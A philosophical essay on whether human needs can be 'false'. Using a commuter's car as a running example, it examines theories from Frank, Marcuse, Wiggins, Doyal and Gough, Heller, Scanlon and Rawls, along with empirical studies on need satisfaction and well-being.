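If people care more about rank in housing than in holidays, they will work longer to pay for bigger houses. Each gains by moving ahead of the neighbours, but once the neighbours do the same, they all have roughly their old rank and less time off. Frank compares this to an arms race. Cars seem to work like houses. A 2007 Swedish survey, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found that people cared a good deal about how their cars compared with others', but much less about how the cars' safety compared.

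The economist Donald Boudreaux objects that government policy should not cater to people's concern about rank, any more than to their prejudice against foreigners. One of Frank's two replies, in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (2024), is that policy already takes account of base motives, since laws against bank robbery respond to greed. This misses the point, because those laws don't count a robber's disappointment as a loss, and Boudreaux can ask why anyone should count an envious neighbour's disappointment as one.

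Frank's other reply is better. People often have to outrank others to get something, even when envy isn't why they want it. A good school is largely one that is better than the others nearby, and houses near good schools cost more. Parents take riskier jobs or work longer hours to bid for these houses, but half the children still attend schools in the bottom half. The commuter may live thirty kilometres from her office because that was the only place she could afford a house near a decent school. She can wish that all the parents would stop bidding without envying any of them.

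The test can also classify the rivalry among the yam growers of Ponapea, which Macpherson's criterion could not. A critic could ask each man whether he would like the contest to end for everyone. His need for a bigger yam is part of a trap if he would, but not if he enjoys the feasts.

### What the critic has to assume

When a need is part of a trap, satisfying it serves the person as long as other people behave as they do. The commuter gets 2 with her car and 0 without it. But when people generally satisfy the need, she is worse off, because she gets 2 when she could have had 3. So, as with Macpherson's criterion, "false" describes the arrangement and not a mistake on her part.

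The verdict on a person's need depends on how she ranks whole social arrangements, and doesn't depend on a claim about human essence. Macpherson's infinite consumer and his developer of human capacities might rank cars and trains differently, but the critic only needs to know her ranking, not which of the two she is. The critic does make the value judgment that an arrangement serves people better when they prefer it, and also needs empirical claims about how the trains would run.

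Inferring a trap from the TikTok figures also requires a model of the chooser. It assumes that students who would pay $24 for an empty platform really prefer it that way, though Sunstein points out that people often predict their own feelings badly. It also assumes that the money students want for leaving alone measures what they would lose. A third of the TikTok users who wished the app did not exist mentioned being addicted to it, and if they stay because they can't stop, that amount is a poor measure of their loss.

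The critic does not have to show that anyone set the trap on purpose, though Kontos's definition of domination requires this. Still, some companies may profit from making the trap worse. iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which mark out people without an iPhone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this may increase demand for iPhones by attaching a stigma to not having one. If so, the bubbles strengthen people's need for an iPhone without making it more useful, which is close to what Marcuse had in mind.

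### People who prefer the traffic

If two of the payoffs change, so that each commuter gets 3 when everyone drives and 2 when everyone takes the train, their need for cars now passes the test. The roads are as crowded and the working hours as long as before, but the commuters like things this way. Yet Marcuse worried most about this kind of contentment.

Some of this contentment may be only apparent. In a field experiment in Saudi Arabia described by the UBS Center (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and his co-authors found that men privately held much more liberal views about women working outside the home than they thought their neighbours did. When the men learned that others shared their views, their behaviour changed quickly. A critic judging by their public behaviour would have thought they supported the old arrangement. Asking people privately how they rank the alternatives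 can reveal when an arrangement like this persists partly because they are mistaken about one another's views.

The test can't help when people also prefer the arrangement privately. Marcuse would say that the arrangement produced their preference, much as a shortage of options can shape what people want. He may be right, but the same is true of people who grew up with trains. If each generation prefers what it is used to, the drivers will vote for cars and their grandchildren, raised in a city of trains, will vote for trains. The test then gives opposite results before and after the change, with no reason to trust either generation over the other.

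Knowledge can also bias the ranking. Sunstein notes that someone who has driven an excellent modern car will not easily wish that everyone had a car from twenty years ago, although people at the time were perfectly satisfied with theirs. The modern driver knows what she would be giving up, but her car also changed the standard by which she judges the old one, so it is hard to say whether she is a better judge than the earlier drivers.

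### Which alternatives count

The commuter's need counted as part of a trap because everyone could have had trains worth 3. If building the railway would cost each commuter more than 1, they would do better to keep the cars. If the employers could move their offices to the suburb, and everyone would get 4 by walking to work, the trains would be a mistake too. A critic has to allow some alternative to the present to find any trap at all, but if she compares the present with a perfect city, she can find one almost anywhere.

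The time span of the comparison also matters. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, object that Frank ignores how capitalism turns luxuries into necessities over time. A product first bought to impress the neighbours may later become cheap and useful to everyone, so people who would abolish it today might regret that in thirty years. Their objection is fair, though a product can also become a necessity because life has grown harder without it, as happened with the car in the suburbs.

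Ending a trap does not always benefit everyone, either. *Cardinal Sins?*, an economic model of competition for status, has a planner choose everyone's consumption to maximise total welfare. In some cases this leaves the rich worse off than they were under competition, because the planner takes account of the harm their spending does to people below them. The rich then have no reason of their own to want the competition to end, and the critic needs a judgment about fairness to say that it should.

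The critic may still have to rely on claims about human nature when deciding what is feasible. Frank argues that the concern for rank evolved because in a famine the people with relatively more food survived. If that is true, the residents of a city that abolished expensive cars might compete over kitchens instead. They might all prefer a life without rivalry, but no change in transport policy would give it to them. Frank's claim is empirical, and his own proposal, a steep tax on spending, doesn't require people to stop caring about rank. They would compete with smaller houses and cheaper cars, and he expects them to be just as satisfied.

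## Judging a need by the harm of going without

The trap test depends on how a person ranks one city against another, and she may rank them badly. David Wiggins's essay "Claims of Need" offers a test that depends less on what anyone prefers. It uses a categorical sense of "need", which covers whatever people must have to avoid harm. Wiggins thought that what people need depends on how the world is, and not only on their minds, as Boltvinik (2018) explains in *Needs*. A man can want a tonic because he believes it will cure his headaches, even if it is coloured water, but he needs it for his headaches only if it does cure them.

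A critic can therefore sometimes show people that they are wrong about their needs. The critic still has to say what counts as harm, which may bring in a theory of what is good for people.

### Wiggins's formula

Wiggins never stated his account fully in one place. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, reconstructs it in terms of possible futures. Let F(t, c) be the set of futures that share the world's actual history up to time t and then unfold in any way that the circumstances c allow. Let h be the standard of harm. Then:

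> At time t, a person needs x at time t₁ if there is a time t₂ at which she suffers harm, by standard h, in every future in F(t, c) where she lacks x at t₁.

At least one future must also leave her unharmed. Otherwise someone whom nothing could save would need everything.

The circumstances c exclude futures that break the laws of physics and those that are economically, technologically or politically unrealistic. They also exclude unacceptable conduct. For example, someone without shoes needs money to buy a pair partly because stealing them would be wrong. The formula therefore contains a value judgment even before anyone says what counts as harm.

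Wiggins thought that vital needs matter most morally. A need is vital if going without would cause serious harm, if the need is entrenched, or hard to change, and if the thing needed has hardly any substitutes. People have a vital need for water but not for a particular brand of bottled water, since they could drink tap water instead.

### The car tomorrow and the car in ten years

Suppose the commuter has to be at her desk tomorrow morning to keep her job. If a colleague could drive her, there is a realistic future in which she has no car and keeps her job, so by Wiggins's formula she needs a way of getting to work but not a car. If nobody could drive her and taxis cost more than she earns, she does need a car, but not the new model, because an old one would get her there.

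With a longer horizon, the answer changes again. In ten years the city could build a railway, or her employer could move the office to the suburb, so there are realistic futures in which she does well without making the journey. Wiggins drew the same conclusion about motorways. In a footnote that Brandon quotes in *The Philosophy of Need*, Wiggins says that the lasting need is for "access" to the places people often have to reach, rather than for "mobility". The subject mattered to him because he had watched planners propose motorways around London in the late 1960s. He thought they were sacrificing the vital interests of some residents for a lesser benefit to a larger number.

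"London needs more motorways" is probably false if it means that Londoners will come to serious harm without them. Brandon, who sides with Barry in thinking that every need serves some further end, replies that the planners meant only that London needs motorways to carry on roughly as it has been. He would rather state that end openly and ask whether it is worth the cost. He also worries that a strict standard of harm suits stingy officials, who can reduce almost any need to bare survival by repeatedly asking whether people really need things. Wiggins, who was alert to this danger, granted that people in general do not need a retinue of a hundred knights, but thought that King Lear, having given up his throne, did need one.

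Brandon is probably right about what the planners meant. But Wiggins's formula is still useful for testing a claim of need, because it makes the speaker consider other ways things could go. Brandon welcomes that exercise but denies that it requires a special sense of "need".

Powerful people can change which futures are realistic, and this is a more serious difficulty for anyone looking for false needs. Suppose car manufacturers lobby against railways for thirty years, until no government would dare to build one. F(t, c) then no longer includes futures with railways, and the commuter's need for a car becomes true, even over a long horizon. A critic could include those futures again by asking what the city could build if its politics were different, but would then have to decide which political facts to treat as fixed, and that can't be settled by a theory of human nature.

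### When a painful loss is worth it

Colton agrees that needs involve avoiding harm, but gives several cases where Wiggins's formula goes wrong. In one, you have a painful appointment with a good dentist tomorrow, and you will get through the day unharmed only if you skip it. The formula implies that you need to skip it, because it covers harm at only one time and leaves out the healthy teeth you will have afterwards.

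In another case, you wake at sunset in a desert, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would each save you. No single one of them is present in every future where you survive, so the formula implies that you don't need any of them in particular. Yet if someone offered you the buggy, you would hardly say that you didn't need it.

Colton compares how a person's life would go with a thing and without it, keeping the past as it was. She needs the thing if, without it, her life would be unsatisfactory for a while, worse during that time than it would be with it, and worse in total over the rest of her life. When the outcome depends on chance, he compares expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. This explains why the commuter needs her seat belt even though she would survive most journeys without it. On Wiggins's formula she doesn't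 need it, because there are realistic futures in which she leaves it off and arrives safely.

The two accounts can give different answers about the car. Suppose that a satisfactory month scores 5, and that the commuter's months with the car each score 5. If she lost it, she would lose her job and spend a year at 2, then find work near home and spend ten years at 6. She would lose 12 × 3 = 36 points in the bad year and gain 120 × 1 = 120 in the good years. On Wiggins's formula, the year of hardship makes the car a need, provided she has no other way to get to work. On Colton's analysis, she doesn't need it, because losing it would leave her better off by 84. If she would never find the nearer job, she needs the car on both accounts.

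Colton wasn't writing about false needs, but his second condition helps to identify them. Some things can fail to be needs simply because life is satisfactory without them, like the heated seat in the commuter's car, which may still do her good. Other things, such as alcohol for someone who drinks to forget his troubles, bring temporary relief but leave the person worse off overall. If he feels that he needs the drink, his need is false in the sense that matters here, because satisfying it does not serve him. Wiggins's formula can't distinguish the heated seat from the drink, since it shows only that people can avoid harm without them.

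To apply the second condition, though, a critic has to judge how well a whole life goes overall. Colton deliberately leaves open whether that depends on pleasure, flourishing or something else. A critic who sees people as Macpherson's infinite consumers would judge a life with the car differently from one who sees them as developers of their human capacities, so the verdict can again depend on a claim about human essence.

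The critic also has to choose the level below which a life is unsatisfactory. Colton suspects that in ordinary speech this level is a life that is going well, which is better than a merely decent one. When a friend says she is doing well, we don't usually ask what she needs. Theorists concerned with justice often set the level lower, so their lists of needs are shorter.

### Needs that rest on desires

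If the commuter wants to drive to the sea on Sunday, she needs petrol, but she could stay at home and then she wouldn't need it. *Necessity and desire*, first published in 1984 by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, asks why claims of need usually move us more than claims of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer depends on where a need comes from. Free volitional needs, like the one for petrol, exist only because of a desire that the person could give up. Constrained volitional needs rest on a desire that the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction. Non-volitional needs don't depend on desire at all, so a sick person needs medicine whether or not she wants it.

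Frankfurt thinks that going without harms people only in the last two cases, so only those needs have special moral force. This is a sensible way to discount many claims of need. If the commuter could stop wanting the new model of car by thinking about something else, her "need" for it deserves no more weight than any other wish.

But perhaps she can't stop wanting the car. If years of advertising and comparison with the neighbours have made the desire too strong for her to give up, it begins to look like a constrained volitional need, and going without the car would hurt her. A seller who makes a desire harder to give up would then make the need more serious. The depth of a desire is irrelevant under Marcuse's origin test, but on Frankfurt's account it can be what gives the need its force. Telling a free desire from a constrained one requires an empirical claim about what people, or at least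 this person, can stop wanting.

The addict's case also shows that harm from going without something is poor evidence that having it is good. Withdrawal harms an addict, but the next dose may harm him too. Colton's second condition handles this better than Frankfurt's distinction. If a terrible month of withdrawal would lead to many better years, the addict doesn't need the drug, although he may well need help getting through withdrawal.

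Frankfurt warned against overstating the importance of needs. He thought it often makes sense to give up something one needs, even badly, for something one merely desires. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which their health requires, and a library extension, which they would much rather have. It would be odd to insist that they choose the equipment. So even if a critic proves that someone doesn't need a thing, that person may still have good reason to want it more than something they do need.

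### What anyone must have in order to act

Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to define harm without first deciding which lives are good. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), they define serious harm as being significantly impaired in pursuing one's goals, whatever they are. Anyone who pursues a goal has to act, and people can act only if their bodies work well enough and they are able to deliberate and choose. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because no one can take part unimpaired in any form of life without them.

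The argument is appealing because people with opposed views of the human essence can accept it. A person needs some degree of health whether they live to consume without limit or to practise self-denial. The argument does rest on claims about human beings, for example that illness interferes with what they do, but these claims are empirical and open to correction.

Health and autonomy are too general to guide a government, so Doyal and Gough add intermediate needs, which they support with evidence from the social sciences. These needs include nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, economic security and education. The ways of meeting them, such as the design of a house, differ between cultures.

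Gasper, in a handbook article also called *Needs*, lays out this theory as a series of levels, from avoiding serious harm down to specific satisfiers and the social conditions that supply them. The commuter's car belongs near the bottom. To avoid serious harm she needs health, and for that she needs food and shelter. To pay for those she needs an income, so she needs her job, and she needs the car to reach the office. A critic can accept the first steps and challenge a later one. Gasper gives a similar example from humanitarian aid. An agency that confuses the need for nutrition with a need for relief food may never consider giving people money or work instead.

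The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, whose work Gasper describes, went further and classified satisfiers by how they affect people's other needs. An inhibiting satisfier meets one need but hinders others, while a synergistic one meets several together. If the commuter's car gets her to work but deprives her of exercise and evenings with friends, it is an inhibiting satisfier, and cycling to a nearby office would probably be a synergistic one. With this distinction, a critic can object to the car without denying that her need to travel is real. Max-Neef also spoke of pseudo-needs, drives whose fulfilment brings no maturely reflective satisfaction, but "maturely" implies an unstated judgment about whose satisfaction counts.

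Other theorists tie harm more closely to life in a particular society. For David Braybrooke, basic needs are whatever people must have to be citizens, parents, householders and workers. David Miller says that people suffer harm when they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society, so literacy is a need in an industrial country even if it wasn't one in a medieval village. This is more realistic than a single list for everyone, but it makes false needs harder to find, because custom partly determines what is decent. Wiggins quotes Adam Smith's remark that necessities include anything that custom makes it indecent for respectable people to lack. If the commuter's clients start to look down on anyone with an old car, she may need a new one to live decently in her line of work. Most critics of consumer society would say that this is how false needs arise.

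Doyal and Gough's test works better here, since driving an old car impairs neither health nor the ability to choose. But it also gives less basis for criticizing the desires of people who are comfortable. A healthy, clear-headed driver who wants a bigger car each year has her basic needs met, and the test, like Nussbaum's list, doesn't show whether her desire for the car is false.

### Soper's dilemma

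The British philosopher Kate Soper admired Doyal and Gough's project and thought it politically better than cultural relativism, which people can use as an excuse to ignore deprivation abroad. But she pointed out that any list of universal needs vague enough for everyone to accept gives no guidance, while a detailed one may only describe the society it was written in. Nobody disputes Aristotle's remark that some conditions are necessary for life or for attaining the good. If he had gone on to say what those conditions were, he might well have listed meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and less for women and slaves.

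Doyal and Gough knew about this danger, and their distinction between needs and satisfiers removes part of it. The distinction works well for shelter but less well for autonomy, where they set two standards. The lower one is the health and autonomy that people require to choose what they do within their own culture. The higher one also requires that they be able to question their culture, take part in politics to change it, or leave and join another. A member of a closed religious community who takes part fully in its life but never learns to question it meets only the lower standard. Someone in her community could reasonably ask why this is a harm to her rather than a feature of a life that outsiders dislike. Doyal and Gough also used welfare statistics to compare countries, and took Sweden, the best performer on average, as the long-term measure for everyone. A reader in another country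 might suspect that this standard partly reflects Swedish culture rather than universal needs.

Doyal replied that relativists can't do without such a standard either. They want to respect many cultures, and presumably they think that pluralism does more good and less harm than dictatorship. To explain why, they have to say something about what allows people to flourish, and without a theory of universal need their explanation is circular. He added that Soper herself had once argued something similar, that Marxists can't criticise capitalism coherently without a universal conception of need.

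Doyal's argument works against anyone who rejects all universal claims, but Soper didn't. It shows that a critic needs some standard that applies across cultures, but his list could still reflect local prejudice, so each item needs its own defence. Food, clean water and safe childbirth are easy to defend, because people in every culture suffer and die without them. Critical autonomy, the ability to question one's own culture, is harder. The best defence is probably that people who can't question their society can't tell anyone, including themselves, whether it harms them. That is a good reason to value critical autonomy, but it is partly a value judgment.

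The political philosopher Raymond Geuss criticised economists for treating preferences as the basis for deciding what to do, and argued that needs can't be reduced to preferences. But he also denied that there are purely objective needs, perhaps biological ones, that we could specify without referring to what people desire. Those desires, in turn, arise from the world around them and are directed at things in it.

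The commuter illustrates both halves of Geuss's view. She needs to get to work whether or not she feels like it, so her need isn't just a strong preference. Yet she needs to travel thirty kilometres partly because she wanted to live near a good school, and she might never have wanted a car if there had been a station at the end of her road. Geuss is persuasive about needs like these, but less so about bodily needs such as iodine, which a child needs regardless of what she or her parents want.

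### What psychologists can add

Doyal and Gough's list includes both clean water and close relationships, but the harm of going without clean water is much easier to measure. Psychologists have tried to find out which experiences people need in order to do well, just as nutritionists found out which vitamins they need. In the best-known attempt, self-determination theory, the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose three basic needs. Autonomy, in their sense, is the feeling of acting willingly rather than under pressure, so someone who gladly follows her parents' advice can have it. Competence is the feeling of being effective at what one does. Relatedness is closeness to other people. Unlike Maslow, whose hierarchy Macpherson disliked, Deci and Ryan don't rank these needs.

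Deci and Ryan claim that people do better when these needs are satisfied, even if they don't care about them. This matters for a theory of false needs because, if people benefited from autonomy only when they valued it, a critic could hardly tell a contented conformist that he was missing something. The conformist could reply that autonomy is good only for people who like it.

Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the claim in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. Their main study was a questionnaire for 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, with an average age of 20. Respondents whose needs were better satisfied reported greater well-being, and each of the three needs predicted this separately. Frustration of each need predicted ill-being. These links were similar in all four countries and no weaker among people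 who had less desire to satisfy the needs. In a smaller study of 685 Belgian and Chinese adolescents, the links also did not depend on how much respondents valued each need. Autonomy and competence each predicted well-being separately in that study, but relatedness did not.

So need satisfaction seems to predict well-being even for people who value it less than others do. But a study of this kind provides little evidence about people who have rejected closeness altogether, because even those who score low on desire for closeness in a sample of young adults are unlikely to have done so. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none, since studies need large samples to detect small differences of this sort.

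A larger problem is how psychologists usually measure needs. Respondents rate how free, capable and loved they feel, and then how well their lives are going. A cheerful person may give high answers to both sets of questions, and a depressed person low answers, even if neither thing causes the other. Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, covering nearly 13,000 people, and found that autonomy and subjective well-being correlated at a little under 0.5 on average, with no clear difference between the regions. That is a sizeable association, equivalent to about a fifth of the variation in well-being, but some of it probably reflects the overlap between feeling free and feeling good. Experiments and studies that follow people over time can reduce this problem in a way that a single questionnaire cannot.

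Psychologists have also studied wants that critics would expect to be false. Dittmar and colleagues (2014) reviewed 259 samples in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*. On the most widely used measures, people who put more weight on money and possessions reported somewhat lower well-being (r = −0.19). This fits the suspicion that they are pursuing things that don't serve them, but the correlation corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variation in well-being, and unhappy people may also turn to shopping for comfort. The finding doesn't justify telling the commuter that her new car is bad for her.

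### Choosing what to measure

Tay and Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, used Gallup surveys of 60,865 people in 123 countries. They measured whether people had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, felt respected, were learning and using their skills, and could choose how to spend their time. They compared these answers with how each person evaluated their life overall and with their positive and negative feelings.

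People whose needs were met did better in every region of the world, which is good evidence against the view that needs are merely local customs. Meeting one need was linked to doing better even when others were unmet, so a hungry person can still benefit from friendship. But which needs mattered most depended on the measure. Food and shelter were most strongly linked to how people evaluated their lives. Social support and respect were most strongly linked to positive feelings. For negative feelings, the most important needs were food and shelter, respect, and autonomy.

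A government that wanted people to rate their lives highly would start with incomes and housing, while one that wanted them to enjoy their days might pay more attention to loneliness, and both could cite the same survey. Gasper makes the point more generally: each standard of well-being generates its own list of needs. Surveys can show what goes with a good score, but only after someone has decided which score to count as good.

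This decision is a value judgment, but it need not involve a claim about human essence. Almost anyone can agree that misery is bad and that people's opinions of their own lives deserve some weight. Such a claim becomes more likely when researchers choose an outcome such as "growth" or "optimal functioning", because they then need a view of what people are growing towards. An abbot and a management consultant could accept the same data on novices who obey every order and still disagree about whether they were functioning well.

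The commuter might rate her life at eight out of ten, since the car lets her keep a good job and a house she loves, and still spend two hours a day irritated and alone. The car serves her if we go by her rating of her life, but it may not if we go by how she feels during the day. Interviewing more drivers won't settle which measure to use.

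## Who decides, and whether public agreement can replace human nature

If evidence can't settle which measure of a good life to use, somebody has to choose one. A critic who chooses one and then calls other people's needs false can expect them to ask what entitles the critic to decide. In 1970 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had "acquired the right to say of others what their true needs are", and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everybody else. Fitzgerald, who edited the 1977 collection containing Macpherson's essay, later made these questions part of a general case against basing politics on needs.

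The British philosopher Antony Flew had argued similarly in that collection. He thought that people who base political appeals on what others supposedly need, rather than on what those others say they want, are often authoritarians. He believed the slogan "to each according to his needs" should make liberals shudder.

Fitzgerald adds that we can find out what people want by asking them or watching what they do, but we can't find out what they need in the same way, so the decision tends to pass to experts. His other main target is the political scientist Christian Bay, who wanted governments to put needs before wants and to learn from social scientists which needs come first. Bay at first defined a need as any tendency whose continued frustration leads to pathological behaviour, such as suicide, psychosis or severe addiction. But somebody has to decide what is pathological, and an old person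 in pain from incurable cancer may choose suicide rationally.

### Did Marcuse want a dictatorship?

Fitzgerald concludes that Marcuse's utopia must involve an "educational dictatorship", in which an enlightened few re-educate everyone else. The phrase does appear in *One-Dimensional Man*, but there Marcuse is discussing an argument he traces from Plato to Rousseau. The argument is that slaves who have learned to be content can't free themselves, so someone else must do it for them. Marcuse says it is easy to ridicule but hard to refute. He also objects that its defenders can't explain who educates the educators, and he calls the only possible excuse for such a dictatorship weak.

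Fitzgerald quotes most of this as if it were Marcuse's own answer, but leaves out the next paragraph, where Marcuse clearly rejects rule by educators. He insists there that slaves must be free for their liberation before they can become free, and cites Marx's view that the working class has to liberate itself. It is less clear how contented people could begin to liberate themselves, and a reader might suspect that Marcuse would need the educators after all.

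Marcuse's critics have better evidence in his essay on free speech, *Repressive Tolerance* (1965). It proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote armament, chauvinism or racial discrimination, and from those that oppose extending social security and medical care. Marcuse also wanted strict new limits on some kinds of teaching, and accepted that these measures amounted to censorship. He thought anyone who had learned to think rationally and independently was qualified to tell progressive movements from regressive ones, but that few people in an indoctrinated society would be. He recommended "the democratic educational dictatorship of free men" in place of Plato's philosopher-kings. MacIntyre commented in The New York Review of Books that this left people to choose between two elites, the repressive one they had and the liberating one Marcuse hoped for.

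In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse wrote that the alternative to the existing system was not a dictatorship or an elite "but the struggle for a real democracy". Yet he added that political privileges for intellectuals might be no worse than government by politicians, generals and businessmen. He repeated this denial in *Partisan Review* (1971), replying to the philosopher Lucien Goldmann. He also said there that only a majority could carry out a socialist revolution, and that until there was one, radical minorities should try to persuade people. Fitzgerald also attributes to him a call for "the dictatorship of an elite over the people", but those words are not in *Repressive Tolerance*, one of the two essays Fitzgerald cites for them.

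The charge of dictatorship is therefore too strong, but the charge of censorship is accurate, and that is enough for MacIntyre's argument. Before most people were free to judge for themselves, somebody would have to decide which groups may not speak. Marcuse wanted to stop certain words and images because they feed a false consciousness that has already entered people's needs. His censors would have to know which needs those were, and it is hard to see how they would differ from the tribunal he had called reprehensible a year earlier.

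### Being right about a need and acting on it

The objection from authority conflates whether a need can be false with who may act on that judgement. The nurse who finds that a young woman is anaemic may be correct that she needs more food and still have no right to make her eat it. If the commuter's neighbour thinks her car is bad for her, he can tell her so or campaign for a railway, but he can't disable the car, even if he is right.

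Bay seems to have seen this. He wrote that to do people good against their will "is to serve people badly". Fitzgerald dismisses such remarks as lip service, because Bay always gives needs priority over wants when the two conflict. But a government can fund clinics before fireworks without forcing anyone to see a doctor. A practical worry remains. People generally think that needs have a stronger claim than wants, so an official who wants to overrule somebody has a reason to call the matter a need. Such misuse doesn't show that needs aren't real, any more than misuse of the words "health" and "security" shows that illness and danger aren't.

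Governments can't avoid the decision by considering only what people want, either. In Perrin's property tax example, someone has to choose between the homeowners and the poor, and asking both groups what they want doesn't settle that choice.

MacIntyre's question about indoctrination concerns knowledge, not authority. If indoctrination were complete, Marcuse could not have noticed it, but it might well be partial. A man who grew up surrounded by cigarette advertisements can still learn that smoking is killing him. A critic's upbringing is still a reason for caution, especially when he doesn't share the needs he calls false, as was perhaps the case with Adorno's remarks on canned soup.

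Fitzgerald's deeper argument starts from a premise close to Kontos's, that every list of needs depends on some model of human excellence. A model that stresses ambition and competition will produce different needs from one that stresses trust and cooperation. Kontos inferred that critics must look for the right model, but Fitzgerald infers that politics should not rest on needs at all. He also argues that even if everyone valued the same things, their consensus would not make the judgment true, just as a consensus that the world is flat would not make it flat.

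He is right about that, but a public standard may have a different purpose. People who share a budget have to decide whose claims to meet first, and a standard they can all accept may work better for this than a true one that only some of them believe. Several philosophers have proposed standards of roughly this kind.

### Heller's single exception

The Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller had lived in a country where officials decided what people needed, and she later co-wrote *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), a book about such societies. In "Can 'True' and 'False' Needs Be Posited?" (1980), she argued that no theorist stands far enough outside society to sort other people's needs into real and unreal ones, so we should recognise as real any need that people feel. Her one exception, taken from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, was a need that someone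 can satisfy only by using others in this way, such as a need to own slaves.

A society may recognise a need without being able to meet it, because no society can satisfy all its members' needs at once. Heller left the choice of which to meet first to democratic debate.

Here a moral rule replaces the claim about human essence. Kant's principle does involve a view of people: he thought they deserve respect because they can set ends for themselves. But someone can accept that people have this ability, and that it deserves respect, without thinking that setting ends is what human beings are for.

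The rule depends little on whether a need serves the person who feels it. It excludes a slave owner's need, even though that need may serve him very well, and allows a drinker's need even while it ruins him, provided he uses nobody else. Heller could accept both results because she wanted to abandon the idea of false needs, not improve it.

A harder case for Heller is a man who can't bear to live near foreigners. He wants them gone, so he isn't using them as a means to anything. Read strictly, her exception doesn't cover him. She could say that he fails to respect them, but people disagree more about what respect requires than about who is using whom. The rule works better for the commuter's car. If badly treated miners dug the metal for it, the commuter benefits from their treatment but doesn't need them to suffer, since well-paid miners could dig the same metal. Heller can therefore recognise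 the need for the car while condemning how the miners are treated.

### Scanlon's monument

Heller gave no standard for ranking the needs she recognised. The American philosopher T.M. Scanlon had already proposed one in "Preference and Urgency" (1975), where he asked how to compare people's claims on our help. He argued that wanting something more does not always give a person a stronger claim to it. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the man cares more about the monument than about food, he would have a stronger claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help cost us the same.

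Scanlon called the strength of such a claim its urgency, which depends on the kind of interest at stake, not on how much the person cares about it. This helps with an example Fitzgerald borrows from the philosopher R.F. Dearden, in which a starving man denies that he needs food because he is engaged in a religious exercise. On Scanlon's view, the man is free to refuse the food, but he can't trade his claim to it for an equally strong claim to bricks.

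Scanlon considered two explanations of why food is more urgent than the monument. One is that food contributes more to a person's well-being, whatever that person thinks. Defending this would require a theory of well-being, and perhaps an essence claim. The other is that people construct a ranking of urgency for use in moral argument, because those with very different preferences still have to justify their decisions to one another. An ascetic, a keen shopper and the builder of the monument disagree about how to live, but each can understand why strangers are more willing to relieve hunger than to pay for his own project.

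The second explanation requires no view of human nature, but a ranking based on it measures what others owe a person, not what is good for him. The monument might be the best thing in the builder's life even if no one owes him help building it. Similarly, the commuter's desire for the new model of car isn't urgent even if she would skip lunch for a year to afford it, but that doesn't show whether the car would do her good.

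A standard that people do accept may also differ from one that they could reasonably accept. In a devout town, everybody, including the sick, might rank a monument above a clinic. If actual acceptance is enough, the sick have no complaint. If the standard has to be one that people could reasonably accept, we can object on their behalf, but we have to explain why putting the monument first is unreasonable. The natural answer is that untreated illness is worse for a person than the lack of a monument. This returns to the first explanation and relies on a view of what is good for people, though for illness a modest view is enough.

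### What Rawls's citizens need

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared people's situations by their shares of primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He described these as things any rational person would want, whatever else they wanted. This sounds like an empirical claim about humans, and a doubtful one, since some monks choose to give up their income. Rawls later admitted the book had been ambiguous and said the list should rest on a moral conception of the person. On this conception, primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens, who have a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life.

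Rawls used the list to decide what people can fairly ask of each other. In a 1982 essay, he imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A government that tried to make them equally satisfied would have to give the second person more money. Rawls opposed this because he held citizens responsible for adjusting their tastes to their fair share. He would give the commuter nothing extra for being miserable in an old car, and he would have no reason to call her desire for a new one false.

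Rawls also suggested adding leisure to the list. People who surf all day off Malibu would then have taken part of their share as free time, and could not expect the public to support them. He considered the change because leaving leisure out seemed unfair to people with jobs, not because anyone had discovered how much leisure human beings need.

Kontos would probably suspect an essence claim here too, since Macpherson's list of essentially human capacities also included moral judgment and rational understanding. Rawls's answer was that he was describing the role of citizen, not human nature. A woman in a closed religious community may believe that she exists to obey God and still agree that, as a citizen, she needs the legal freedom to leave her church in case she changes her mind. This is a good answer for anyone who already accepts democratic citizenship. Someone who rejects it will ask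 why the needs of citizens should count for so much, and Rawls could reply only with the value judgment that people ought to live together as free equals.

Amartya Sen objected to Rawls that a person who uses a wheelchair can do much less with a given income than a person who can walk. Rawls might address the unfairness by adjusting the shares. But the objection also shows that Rawls's list is far from a test of what serves someone, because two people with identical shares may live very differently.

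### Arguing about shelter

Rawls drew up his list on citizens' behalf, hoping they would accept it. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in "Talking about Needs" (1989) that deciding what people need is itself a political struggle. Almost everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter, but people disagree about whether that means a warm grating to sleep on, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home.

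Fraser also described how government funding changed American shelters for women whose husbands beat them. Feminists set up the first shelters, where the women helped one another, and argued that the women needed jobs, child care and affordable housing as well as a safe place to sleep. When local governments began to pay for the shelters, professional social workers came to work in them. They tended to treat the women as clients with psychological problems who needed therapy rather than housing.

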